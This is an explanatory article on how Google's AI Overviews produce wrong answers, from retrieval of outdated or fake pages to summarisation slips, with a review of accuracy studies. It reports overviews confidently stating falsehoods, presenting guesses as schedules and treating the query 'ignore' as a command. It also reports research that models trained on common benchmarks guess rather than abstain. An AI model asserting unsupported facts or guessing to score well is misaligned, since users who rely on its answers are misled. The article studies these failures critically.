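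It is unclear how common these errors are. In *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive reports its own count from 178 prompts about brands, put to seven AI models. The 36% combines different products, so it is not an error rate for overviews.

### When people find out

Almost anyone can reject the glue on sight, but the error in the Christmas cake recipe is harder to spot. Gargano saw it as soon as she read the baking time, but a first-time baker, who needs a recipe more, might not notice until the cake was burning. The cook would discover the mistake in the key lime pie only when it was served, and might then blame Inspired Taste, whose name was on the recipe. Undercooked chicken is more serious because it can look and taste fine. PPC Land raises the danger of wrong temperatures for poultry but reports no case of illness.

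Readers can hardly tell from looking at a phone number whether it is correct, because a stranger's number has as many digits as a police station's and perhaps the same area code. Some callers discover the mistake as soon as someone answers, as the one who rang the former Funcom developer presumably did. Rivlin found the call reassuring and learned the truth from his card statement. The people who left voicemails for Mitchell's husband may still believe that the police received them.

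## How does the search step lead to wrong or outdated pages?

The joke about glue on pizza and the rejected opening date for duck season both appeared in overviews after the search step retrieved pages containing them. Errors like these start before the model writes anything, sometimes because the system misreads the query.

### Misread searches

In May 2026, AI Overviews treated the search "ignore" as a command instead of a word to define. Google's head of search confirmed the fault, according to MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026). The word "remember" caused a similar problem that month. In June, *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) described a Reddit user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" to learn what the phrase implies. The user got the reply "the feeling is mutual". Mehta got a similar reply to the same phrase,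 and a mix of affection and sensible explanations for other endearments. Ordinary results about the phrase still appeared below the overview.

A language model receives both its instructions and the user's words as text, which may be why it treated "ignore" on its own as an instruction. Mistakes like these are obvious, and readers can scroll past them. A misreading is harder to notice when the answer would be right for a slightly different question.

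*EviNote-RAG* (2025), a paper about a method for taking notes on search results before answering, describes a test question about the Best Picture of 1976. That could mean the Oscar winner at the 1976 ceremony, which honoured films from 1975, or the best film released in 1976, which won in 1977. The test used the second meaning, so the right answer was *Rocky*. The paper reports that a standard system fetched pages about the 1976 ceremony and answered from those, while the note-taking system first matched each ceremony to its films and got the answer right. But many people who type that question will mean the ceremony, so a good overview would name both winners.

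Many searches don't name a year. *TempRetriever* (2025) tried to fill the gap with a small language model that guessed the year of an event from a short description. The model picked the right year out of 21 possibilities 20% of the time, and its average error was three and a half years. Those were past events, which could have happened in any of the 21 years. The year should be easier to guess when a user searches for the start of a summer fair, because they nearly always mean the next one.

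When NHS library staff in England asked Google, "what are the key parts of the NHS 10-year plan?", the overview drew on earlier 10-year plans as well as the current one. According to the NHS's *Google AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the wording of the question may have been partly to blame for the error.

### Searches with no good answer

Google's 2024 post gives "How many rocks should I eat?" as an example of a data void. According to the post, practically nobody had searched for this before the screenshots spread, and hardly any web pages considered it seriously. A satirical article addressed the question, and a company that makes geological software had republished the article. Google wrote that the overview "faithfully linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question".

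In its 2025 documents, Google mentions improvements designed to limit overviews on searches like this, such as "uncommon or nonsensical searches." But Barry Schwartz reported in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (October 2026) that Google often shows an overview when it can't match any specific page or takes the query for a typing error. He searched for a made-up string of letters and got the reply, "It looks like your message might have been a typo or random keyboard input." He doubted that the behavior was new.

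That reply fits poorly with the stated policy, but it isn't an error, because it states nothing false and is a kind of abstention, written out instead of left blank. Schwartz complains more broadly that Google wants to answer every query, "even when there is no answer".

This matters more for sensible questions that have no answer yet. Suppose a village committee hasn't set the date of this year's fête. Searches for the date are common, and the web has plenty of text about the fête, all from earlier years. A filter that looks for a shortage of good pages could easily miss the problem.

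Some information that people can find online is unavailable to the AI. Researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) examined more than 14,000 search results and found that overviews left out information from better sources that restrict the software Google uses to collect training text for Gemini. NJIT's *Data Scientists Say It's Not You, It's Google* doesn't single out local news, but if the only newspaper that printed an event's new date restricts that software, the overview may have to rely on older pages that don't.

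### Last year's page

Annual events are especially prone to stale answers. Suppose a summer fair was held on Saturday, July 12, in 2025 and will be on Saturday, July 11, in 2026. The 2025 page has had a year to gain links from the local paper, the tourist board and blogs, and search engines have long treated links as a sign that a page is useful. The 2026 page may be only a week old or may not exist yet, so the search may return the 2025 page instead.

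The two pages are also nearly identical, with the same name, field, car park and cake competition. They differ by one digit in the year and one in the date. If the search doesn't include a year, its words match both pages equally well. People who follow an overview based on the older page will arrive at the fair a day late.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran trending American searches through Google for 40 days in spring 2026 and compared the overviews with the pages they cited. In one mild case, the overview said the 2026 Oscars were "scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m. ET" on March 15. The cited pages gave the date and time of the show but no end time. One mentioned 10:30, but for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the usual length as about three and a half hours.

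A show of that length starting at 7 pm would also end at 10:30, so the overview's figure was a reasonable guess. But the overview called the time "scheduled", presenting an estimate based on an old time and an average as a plan. Xu and colleagues graded the claim "vague", meaning that the sources support it only in broader terms, and they count vague claims as supported in their totals. A date or time taken from another year can therefore pass when an overview is checked against its links.

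Google doesn't seem to avoid such questions. In the same data, 313 of the 431 searches that began with "when" (73%) produced an overview.

### Experiments with outdated documents

Two sets of experiments have measured how an outdated document affects an answer. The researchers gave documents directly to language models rather than testing Google's overviews, so they knew exactly which documents each model received.

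In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and turned them into questions with a current answer and an outdated one. They also built a search engine that held both old and new versions of the articles. When it ignored dates, its first five results included an outdated version for 88% of questions and a current version for 87%. When the researchers made it favour newer pages, outdated versions appeared for 50% of questions, but current versions also appeared less often, for 70%.

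They then tested what models do with the results. Each model received one passage with the current answer and two on the subject that didn't answer the question. In a second round, it also received one outdated passage. The prompt included the current date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

| Model | Right answers without the outdated passage | Right answers with it | Wrong answers without it | Wrong answers with it |
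| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 69% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

In the remaining cases the model gave no definite answer. Listing the newest passage first raised the largest model's accuracy from 81% to 88% but lowered the Qwen model's from 54% to 41%, so a search company can't assume that a fix for one model will work for another.

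The models did worst when the search found only outdated passages. They often gave confident wrong answers then, but were more likely to admit uncertainty when the search found no useful passage. An overview about a fair has only outdated information to draw on whenever last year's page is online and this year's isn't.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their outdated pages were earlier versions of the same articles, and so were more alike than outdated pages on the real web. This matters less for annual events, since organisers often copy last year's page and change the numbers.

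In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (September 2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platform rules where the correct answer had reversed. When a model answered a question correctly on its own, they showed it one genuine but outdated document and asked again. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model switched to a wrong answer 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their own knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

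Much stronger models can also make this mistake. When given outdated documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrongly answered 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly without them. Models in the main tests followed current documents 97% to 100% of the time, but they were poor at noticing when a document was outdated.

Google doesn't publish the instructions it gives the model behind its overviews. But it builds overviews to show only what top web results support, so the instructions probably resemble those in the condition where the model must follow the document. A model writing an overview about a village fair is also at a disadvantage compared with the models in this experiment, because it is unlikely to have the right date in memory.

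Dates on the documents did little to solve the problem when Ahmed and colleagues tested 50 of the reversals. They kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the old advice was still valid in one version and out of date in the other. When the text also stated when the old advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model switched in 47, and in all 50 when the information was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

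A fair's organisers could add a line such as "This programme was for 2025 only; it does not apply to later years." This would probably help more than a date at the top of the page, though nobody has tested it on AI overviews.

The same researchers tried sorting documents by both relevance and date before giving them to the model. With accurate dates, this cut the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top. Wrong dates are a risk on the web, where a new footer can make a three-year-old programme look recently updated.

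### Pages that were never true

One well-known wrong release date came from a page that had never been correct, rather than one that was out of date. The journalist Jason Schreier was about to tell his children about a sequel to Disney's *Encanto* when he scrolled down and realised that there wasn't one. In *Google search hallucinates Encanto 2*, Simon Willison repeated the search and got the same overview, which gave a title, a plot, the directors' names and a US release date of August 25, 2024.

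The first link led to Idea Wiki, a site openly devoted to fans' ideas for films and series that don't exist. The date came from a box of imaginary facts on its *Encanto 2* page. Nobody is making that film, so it has no official page. This left a data void, and the fan page matched the query almost perfectly.

Willison called the result a hallucination, and some readers objected that the model had only summarised what it received. He agreed that this was not the classic kind of hallucination, but kept the word because the system as a whole was making untrue statements about the world. The readers were right on the narrow definition, but Willison made a stronger practical point, that searches for sequels that don't exist are common, so Google could learn to recognise them. The overview also contained a simple warning sign, because it described the film as "scheduled for release" on a date about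 five months in the past.

False pages have also misled people when no AI overview was involved. On Halloween in 2024, thousands of people went to central Dublin for a three-hour parade that nobody had organised, and the Irish police had to announce that there wasn't one. The false listing came from My Spirit Halloween, a website that lists Halloween events around the world to earn advertising money. Gizmodo's *AI Slop Website Sent Thousands of People to a Halloween Parade* describes the site as an apparent AI content farm that aims to rank high in Google's results. The site blamed a mistake by its content writer.

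A web page falsely announced the Dublin parade, and Gizmodo's account doesn't mention an overview. But overviews also draw on web pages, and a page that presents a nonexistent event as fact has little competition because people rarely publish pages saying that an event isn't happening.

Other false pages are part of a fraud, such as the fake customer service numbers that scammers post on review sites. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an FBI case against an Oregon man and an accomplice. The FBI alleges that they took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. The man had posted on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as an injured American football player for the San Francisco 49ers. According to court documents, some of the women became suspicious and looked him up, and search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a player.

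He had also posted screenshots of an overview that listed him as a 49ers receiver. Google had apparently taken the claim from his own posts, and he could now present the overview as independent confirmation. It isn't clear that he set out to influence overviews. He may just have posted a lot and found the result useful.

Google seems to rely less on such sites in overviews than in ordinary results. Xu and colleagues found that social networks, video sites and forums supplied 14% of the links in overviews, compared with 41% of those on the first page of results. That helps most when better sources are available, and there may be few for a man with no real football career. Readers also may not find an overview's sources among the results below it, since nearly 30% of the sites that overviews cited were missing from the first page.

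### Breaking news

In the first hours after an accident, many web pages cover it, but most of their text is still changing. Reporters repeat early accounts, correct them and add background, and an old version of a story may stay online beside the new one.

After the Air India crash in June 2025, some people who searched for news of it saw an overview that said the aircraft was an Airbus, in some versions an Airbus A330-243. It was a Boeing 787. BGR's *Google AI Overviews Strike Again Following The Fatal Air India Crash* suggests that the system may have combined details from reports that mentioned both manufacturers. If that guess is right, the mistake came partly from the writing step. Google removed the answer. Answers varied with the wording of the search, so other people may have seen the right manufacturer, and nobody outside Google knows how many saw the wrong one.

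Google's guidance on breaking news became less specific shortly before the crash. The May 2025 edition of its *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* dropped the March edition's statements that overviews "may not appear" for breaking stories and that AI Mode was more likely to fall back on ordinary links for current events. The deletions don't prove that Google changed how the software works, and the high-confidence condition remained. But readers of the May edition would have had no reason to expect overviews to be absent from searches about the crash.

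### Structured data and running text

Structured data could prevent some of these errors. When a shop changes its Friday closing time, the owner updates the listing, but the old time can remain in directories, blogs and PDFs elsewhere on the web. If an event listing has a labelled date, software can compare it with today's date and drop past events, without having to work out from a paragraph which year is meant.

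Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Showcases Events With New Results* (November 2025) described a Google test in which overviews displayed event listings instead of a written summary. Vijay Chauhan, who spotted the test, called it "full of bugs" because he couldn't open the details of any event.

A labelled field can still hold a false value, as the box of facts about *Encanto 2* did. A listing can also lack the fields it needs. Christina Weaver's search for Alaska's snipe season would have gone wrong with any listing that allowed only one opening date per state.

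An AI overview may contradict the shop listing below it even when the listing is correct. Map Observer's *Fixing Google AI Overviews Business Hours Errors* (2026) relays complaints from a forum for local search specialists that Google's panel and Maps showed a business's current hours while the overview gave old ones, sometimes from files that were years out of date. Its example is a dental practice in Leeds that has cut its Friday hours. Maps shows the practice as closed, but the overview says "Open until 7:00 PM".

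Map Observer thinks the model is probably relying on old training data, but reports no test of this. Retrieval is a simpler explanation for the overviews that took their hours from an old file, because the search step could have fetched that file along with newer pages. Shelby (2026) also attributes such errors to retrieval, warning in *Your Biggest AI Search Risk Is Conflicting Information About Your Brand* that conflicting information about a business can lead AI systems to outdated facts.

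Google doesn't say in its 2025 documents whether its Knowledge Graph or an ordinary web page takes priority when the two disagree. If the listing doesn't automatically take priority, the dentist's listing with the new hours is only one of several sources, including a forgotten PDF. A patient who sees both answers on the same screen has good reason to prefer the listing, because the practice can edit it.

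## Why can the summary be wrong when the right page was found?

Finding the right page makes a right answer much more likely, but the model still has to read the text and write the summary. A short formula shows how the two steps combine:

P(correct) = s·a + (1 − s)·b

The chance that the retrieved text contains the fact that applies to the question is s. The chance of a right answer is a when the text contains that fact and b when it doesn't. With illustrative values of s = 0.95, a = 0.97 and b = 0.20, the chance of a right answer is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.9315, so about 6.9% of answers would be wrong.

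In 2.85% of searches, the fact was in the text and the model still got it wrong. In another 4%, the fact was missing and the model answered anyway. More than half of the errors come from the one search in 20 where the text didn't contain the answer. If the system always abstained in those cases, about 2.9% of searches would end in a wrong answer. It would also lose the correct guesses, which make up only 1% of searches.

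The value of s depends heavily on the subject. It must be close to 1 for the boiling point of water. For the date of a village fête it might be 0.6, and with the same a and b, about 34% of answers would be wrong.

Search can find the right page without giving the model the right fact. According to a November 2026 Google document quoted in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), Google's software checks that the ranked results are relevant, then gives the model "snippets from these articles" as the basis for the overview. A snippet is only part of a page, so an overview could link to the right page even though the model never received the part with the answer.

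That may explain an error about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes some of the failures from a test of overviews that the AI startup Oumi ran for the New York Times. For a question about the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google found the website that lists Ma as a member, but the overview said there was no record of his induction. The extract may have left out his name, or the model may have overlooked it. If the extract left it out, the overview should have said only that it hadn't found him, not that no record existed.

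In the same test, one question was which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found a suitable tourism website, but the overview named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. The Neuse also flows past Goldsboro and is much better known, so the model may have given the more familiar name without accounting for the word "west".

### When the sources disagree

Oumi's test also included a question about when Bob Marley's former home in Jamaica became a museum. The overview gave 1987, but the right year is 1986. It cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page. According to razomua.media's *Google Answers Correctly 9 Out of 10 Times*, two of the three pages didn't contain the date, while the Wikipedia page gave two contradictory years and the overview used the wrong one.

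The search found a page with the right answer, but the same page also gave a wrong one. The two other links looked like extra support but added none. A careful person would have looked for a better source, such as the museum itself, or reported both years, and the overview had room to say that sources differ.

Researchers only partly understand how a model chooses between pages that disagree. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) gave models real web pages that disagreed on contentious questions, then altered the pages to see what changed the answers. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. The questions had yes-or-no answers and the models are now old, so the result may not apply to a question like what year a museum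 opened. If it does, a travel blog titled "When did the Bob Marley Museum open?" would have an advantage over the museum's own history page, regardless of which was correct.

Choosing the answer that appears on the most pages isn't safe either. Ten blogs that copied the wrong year, 1987, from the same place amount to one source, but they would outnumber a single correct page.

### Two things with the same name

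An overview can also be wrong when every source is right, if the sources are about different things. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this entity conflation, which means treating two particular people, places, businesses or other things as one.

Suppose two towns called Springfield each have a public library. One closes at 8 pm on Tuesdays and the other at 5 pm. An overview might give the first library's address with the second's closing time, and link to an accurate page for each. After the hunting case in Idaho, staff found a similar error when they searched for the rules on a local river and got those for a river in Arkansas.

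Local pages make it easy to confuse towns that share a name because they are written for local people. "Springfield" may appear twenty times on a library's page, with the state named only in the postal address at the bottom, which an extract could easily leave out. Query fan-out may add to the risk, since each extra search could bring in a page about the wrong town. The user's location helps when they search for somewhere nearby, but not when they are planning a trip.

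The same thing happens with products, recipes and people. Two ovens with different cleaning instructions may have model numbers that differ by one letter. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Stein told CNN that Google calls it a "loss" when an AI answer mixes up information.

### Missing conditions and added details

Rules and opening hours often come with conditions, and a short summary has to leave things out. The date in the Alaska snipe case was correct for some regions, but the overview left out the regions. A swimming pool's page might list its hours as "open until 9 pm, except during school holidays". If the overview keeps only the first half, it will be wrong during the holidays.

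A summary can easily lose the conditions that limit a fact because they often appear elsewhere on the page. A table may give the region in a heading and the date several rows below, or a footnote may exclude public holidays. Someone who opens the page can see the layout, but a model may receive only an extract containing the date.

Combining pages creates more conditions to keep track of. Google's guide for website owners explains query fan-out using the search "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". The related searches might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". An overview that combines pages from both searches has to keep the advice to keep the dog off the grass for a day with the herbicide, and the advice to let the dog out as usual with hand weeding.

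An overview can also make the opposite mistake and add something the page doesn't say. A page announces that a fair starts at 10 am, and the overview says that it runs from 10 am to 4 pm. Most event listings give an end time, so the model is likely to write one even when the page doesn't. MediaPost's *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that Google explained the underlying problem in guidance for people who publish AI-written content. Google wrote that generative models predict a likely sequence of words from their training data rather than retrieve facts.

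The retrieved text makes the right words more likely to appear in an overview, but it doesn't rule out wrong ones. If the overview invents an end time for a fair, that time may be correct, since many fairs close at four. This makes invented details hard to notice, and hard to train away if graders check only whether the answer is true.

### Dates and time zones

A language model has no clock and does not change after training. Unless the search software includes today's date in the text it sends to the model, the model can only infer the date from other text, and much of its training text was written years earlier. The "Is it 2025?" errors are what you would expect from a system that lacked the date or failed to use it.

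Ouyang and colleagues included the current date in their prompts, and the models still gave outdated answers. Supplying the date isn't enough because the model also has to compare it with the date on the page and work out that "this Saturday" in an article from last July has passed.

Some pages give a rule instead of a date, such as "the third Saturday in July". The model then has to work out that this means July 18 in 2026, and it may instead repeat the 2025 date, which it has seen more often.

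The way models process numbers may add to the difficulty. Models split text into tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each, and these don't always match the day, month and year. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of 20250312, which can be split into 202, 503 and 12. On the paper's set of 6,500 questions about interpreting and calculating dates, accuracy was up to 10 percentage points lower where uncommon dates, such as those in the distant past or future, were severely split. The date of a fair next month isn't uncommon in that sense, so the effect on everyday searches is probably smaller.

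Converting between time zones also requires a calculation, and the usual time difference is sometimes wrong. London is normally five hours ahead of New York. In 2026, the United States moved its clocks forward on March 8 and Britain did so on March 29, so for three weeks the gap was four hours. The Oscars ceremony on March 15 began at 7 pm in New York, which was 11 pm in London. A model that applied the usual five hours would give midnight, and a British viewer who relied on that answer would miss the first hour.

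In its 2025 document, Google called maths "a known challenge area for large language models" and warned that AI Mode could still make errors with it. Models have since become far better at maths, but the safest approach is still to pass date calculations to ordinary calendar software, which already has the rules for leap years and clock changes.

### Why models answer when they should abstain

Abstaining would remove more than half of the errors in the example at the start. Part of the reason systems don't do it more often is how developers test and train models.

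*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 20% chance of being right should guess, because a guess is worth 0.2 points on average and a blank is worth nothing. Nine of the ten widely used AI tests examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests will get a model that guesses.

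OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, illustrated the point with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

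Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions include the confidence a model needs before it should answer. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining scores zero. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores an average of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, so declining is better. At 75% confidence, answering and declining have the same expected score of zero.

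The paper also gives a reason why models are especially likely to invent rare facts. If a fact appears only once in the training text and can't be worked out from a pattern, the first stage of training gives the model little basis for distinguishing the true version from a plausible false one. Many local facts are of this kind. Better scoring can only train a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the fact, and the model has to be able to detect when it does.

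Retrieval should make this easier, since the evidence is there to inspect. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper written largely at Google, defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. To apply this definition at scale, the researchers had a language model label each pair of question and text. Its labels agreed with those of human experts on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

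They then sorted several models' answers by whether the text was sufficient. The larger models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did very well when the text was sufficient. When it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models made mistakes or declined even when the text was sufficient.

The most worrying result was for Gemma, one of Google's smaller models, which gave wrong answers to only 10.2% of questions when it had no documents, largely because it declined so many. That rose to 66.1% when it was given documents that didn't contain enough information. The irrelevant or incomplete text seems to have made the model more likely to answer without giving it the facts it needed. Ouyang and colleagues later found, similarly, that outdated passages led to more confident errors than passages with no answer in them.

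Joren and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the system declined to answer when a score was low. The score combined the label for whether the retrieved text was sufficient with the model's own estimate of its confidence. This raised the share of right answers by 2 to 10% among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models still answered.

The gain is modest because a system that abstains also withholds some right answers. The table extends the example from the start of the section to 10,000 searches. In the last row, the system detects 80% of cases where the fact is missing but also withholds 5% of answers where it is present.

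| Policy | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer | 9,315 | 685 | 0 |
| Abstain exactly when the fact is missing | 9,215 | 285 | 500 |
| Abstain with an imperfect detector | 8,774 | 351 | 875 |

The imperfect detector prevents 334 wrong answers but also blocks 541 right ones. A company that counts satisfied users may not like that tradeoff. The tradeoff looks better for a search engine than for a chatbot, because the ordinary links remain when the overview is absent, and most of the 541 people who lose a right answer could find it with a click. Abstaining is the better choice for a phone number or a hunting date, where a wrong answer is far worse than an extra click.

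Since those papers appeared, some developers have greatly reduced guessing by their models. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports results from AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual knowledge. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The model declined to answer most of the rest.

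| Model | Share of missed questions on which it guessed |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These figures are easy to misread as error rates. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, the model with a 50% rate answers 20 wrongly, while the model with a 4% rate answers only one or two wrongly.

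The test doesn't allow web search, so the models answer from memory. It measures whether a model declines to answer when it lacks a fact. That is useful for an overview when the search finds nothing, but the test doesn't measure whether the model will reject an outdated page, such as last year's programme. None of the three models is known to write the ordinary overview. Still, a spread from 4% to 50% among models released at about the same time suggests that the amount of guessing depends largely on how developers train them.

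### Google's accuracy checks

Google says in a 2025 document that before it released AI Overviews, it used human quality raters, compared versions side by side, and had testers try to provoke bad answers. It says it also continually reviews overviews for factuality, length, format and clarity. Google reported "major gains in areas like factuality and freshness" since the early experiments, but gave no figures.

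Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* (November 2026) gives a fuller account. It explains how Google chooses links, how it checks responses and links for accuracy before a response appears, how evaluation continues afterwards, and what website owners can do when an AI answer misattributes their content.

In the passage Schwartz quotes, Google uses the term "corroboration" for linking a response to pages that support it. Which links appear also depends on their quality and relevance, the screen layout and the diversity of the sources. The model may therefore have used a page that the overview doesn't link to.

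Corroboration should catch the fair's invented end time, if it checks each detail. It helps much less with the other errors. The Wikipedia page about the Bob Marley Museum did support 1987, since it gave both years. An old programme supports last year's date, and each library page supports its half of the Springfield answer. To catch these errors, the system would have to check whether the source is current, whether it concerns the right place, and whether a better source disagrees.

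British regulation may be one reason for the new document. On June 3, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed duties on Google. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to publish an explanation of the steps it takes to "ensure and measure the factuality" of its AI search features. Most of the duties took effect on December 3, less than two weeks after Google's document appeared.

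Google has to explain how it measures factuality, but the notice doesn't require it to publish the results, so it could comply in full and still leave the public without an error rate.

razomua.media reports that one of Google's internal measures is SimpleQA Verified, a smaller and more carefully selected version of the SimpleQA test. The original test contains only questions whose answers shouldn't change over time. That makes grading fair and simple, but it excludes opening hours, this year's event dates and most other facts that change. A model could score higher on the test every year without getting better at answering questions about those facts.

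### Is "hallucination" the right word?

Researchers who study automatic summaries had a precise meaning for "hallucination" before chatbots became popular. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, compared summaries with their source documents and counted any distortion of the source or addition to it as a hallucination. By this standard, even a true detail is a hallucination if the page doesn't mention it, but a false claim accurately repeated from the page is not.

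The definition is useful to engineers because it separates faults in the writing from faults in the search. If an overview faithfully repeats an imaginary release date from a fan site, as happened with *Encanto 2*, engineers need to fix the search step, because a more faithful model won't help. But the definition doesn't match what users care about. An overview that sends a family to last year's fair can count as faithful, while one that correctly guesses when this year's fair ends counts as unfaithful.

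Google's assurance that overviews generally don't hallucinate depends on the narrow meaning of "hallucinate". But Google uses the broad meaning when it writes about AI Mode, and the guidance that MediaPost covered also uses the word for inaccuracies in AI output. A reader could therefore easily mistake the assurance for a promise of accuracy.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) reject the word "hallucination" because it implies that a model is trying to perceive the world and failing. They prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. That term fits a chatbot answering from memory better than it fits an overview, which at least draws on sources that somebody may have checked.

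"Error" is usually a better word than "hallucination" for a wrong opening time, because a user can rarely tell whether it came from an outdated page, a page about another town with the same name, or a detail the AI invented. "Hallucination" is better reserved for statements that none of the sources contain.

Word choice can also shift responsibility. Saying that an overview merely summarised a bad page puts the blame on the page, even though Google's software selected it and presented the result as an answer. According to Forrester, two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. On that view, a company can't excuse a false answer just by showing that each fact in it came from somewhere else.

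## How often are the overviews wrong, and do their links support them?

In the best-known test of AI Overviews, about one answer in eleven was wrong. The test used obscure trivia, so the error rate for questions about closing times or fireworks could be higher or lower. Estimates of the share of claims in overviews that the linked pages support range from 57% to 89%.

Truth and support are separate measures. A link can support a wrong answer, and a right answer can lack a supporting link.

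### The test for the New York Times

The AI startup Oumi ran each of the 4,326 short factual questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA set as a Google search in October 2025, and again in February 2026 after Google had moved its overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The first two rows below give the figures from *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of a New York Times article. The third row combines those figures.

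| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overviews with the right answer | 85% | 91% |
| Right answers that the links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both right and fully supported | about 54% | about 40% |

Oumi puts the last figure at 39%. So wrong answers became rarer between the two rounds, but the links became less likely to support everything in the overview.

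Oumi's software opened each results page, expanded the overview and converted a screenshot of it to text. It also fetched the linked pages and extracted the passages the links pointed to. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer, while Oumi's model, HallOumi++, checked each claim against the extracted passages.

An overview counted as right if it answered the question correctly, whatever else it stated, but it counted as fully supported only if the passages backed every claim. If an overview gives the correct year for a museum's opening but adds a remark about the garden that no source mentions, it is right but not fully supported. The 56% therefore doesn't mean that the links failed to confirm the answer itself in more than half of cases. Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims.

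Oumi graded fewer than 4,326 overviews because some searches produced none, and it analysed only overviews whose links all led to specific passages that its software could find. If Google's system links differently when its confidence in an answer is lower, the overviews that Oumi left out may have been better or worse than those it graded.

### Objections to the Oumi test

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the New York Times that the test had "serious holes". He said that SimpleQA contains errors and that its questions don't reflect what people search for. Readers of the article also objected that an AI system had graded the AI-generated answers.

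The complaint about AI grading is a weak objection to the 91% figure, because comparing a short answer with a known one is easy. Deciding whether a passage supports a sentence is harder. Oumi checked its graders by hand on a small sample. On 25 accurate overviews, it reports no false positives from HallOumi and about 3% false negatives. This is limited evidence that the graders are reliable, and Oumi also uses the study to advertise its tools.

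HallOumi did less well in an outside check of its older, public version. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's verdicts with those of human coders on 100 statements from overviews. The verdicts matched on 81. In 16 of the other 19 cases, the coders found support and the model did not. If the newer version is also too strict, the true share of right answers without full support is below 56%.

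Google researchers tested how much the errors in the benchmark matter. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes how they cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000, removing near-duplicates and questions with conflicting sources. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1% on the original set and 55.6% on the final one. Oumi cites similarly small differences in its reply to Google.

But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. In the steps for conflicting sources, the researchers removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 12%. The model's score rose from 54.0% to 56.5%, before a last step that made the set harder lowered it again. A few bad reference answers matter much more for a system that scores 91% than for one that gets half the questions wrong. If 3 in 100 reference answers were wrong and the overviews had those questions right, the true error rate would be 6%, not 9%. Bad reference answers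 can't easily explain the improvement from 85% to 91%, though, because Oumi used the same questions both times.

Google is right that the questions are unusual. OpenAI's original paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), states that SimpleQA was meant to be hard for the leading models of the time, which got fewer than half the answers right. The Decoder reports that at least one model had already failed each question beforehand, and that the benchmark is meant for models without internet access. Questions chosen this way should produce more errors than ordinary searches do.

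Other selection rules have the opposite effect. Besides leaving out facts that change, SimpleQA requires each question to have a single answer and to have been answerable as of 2023, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a paper about another hallucination test.

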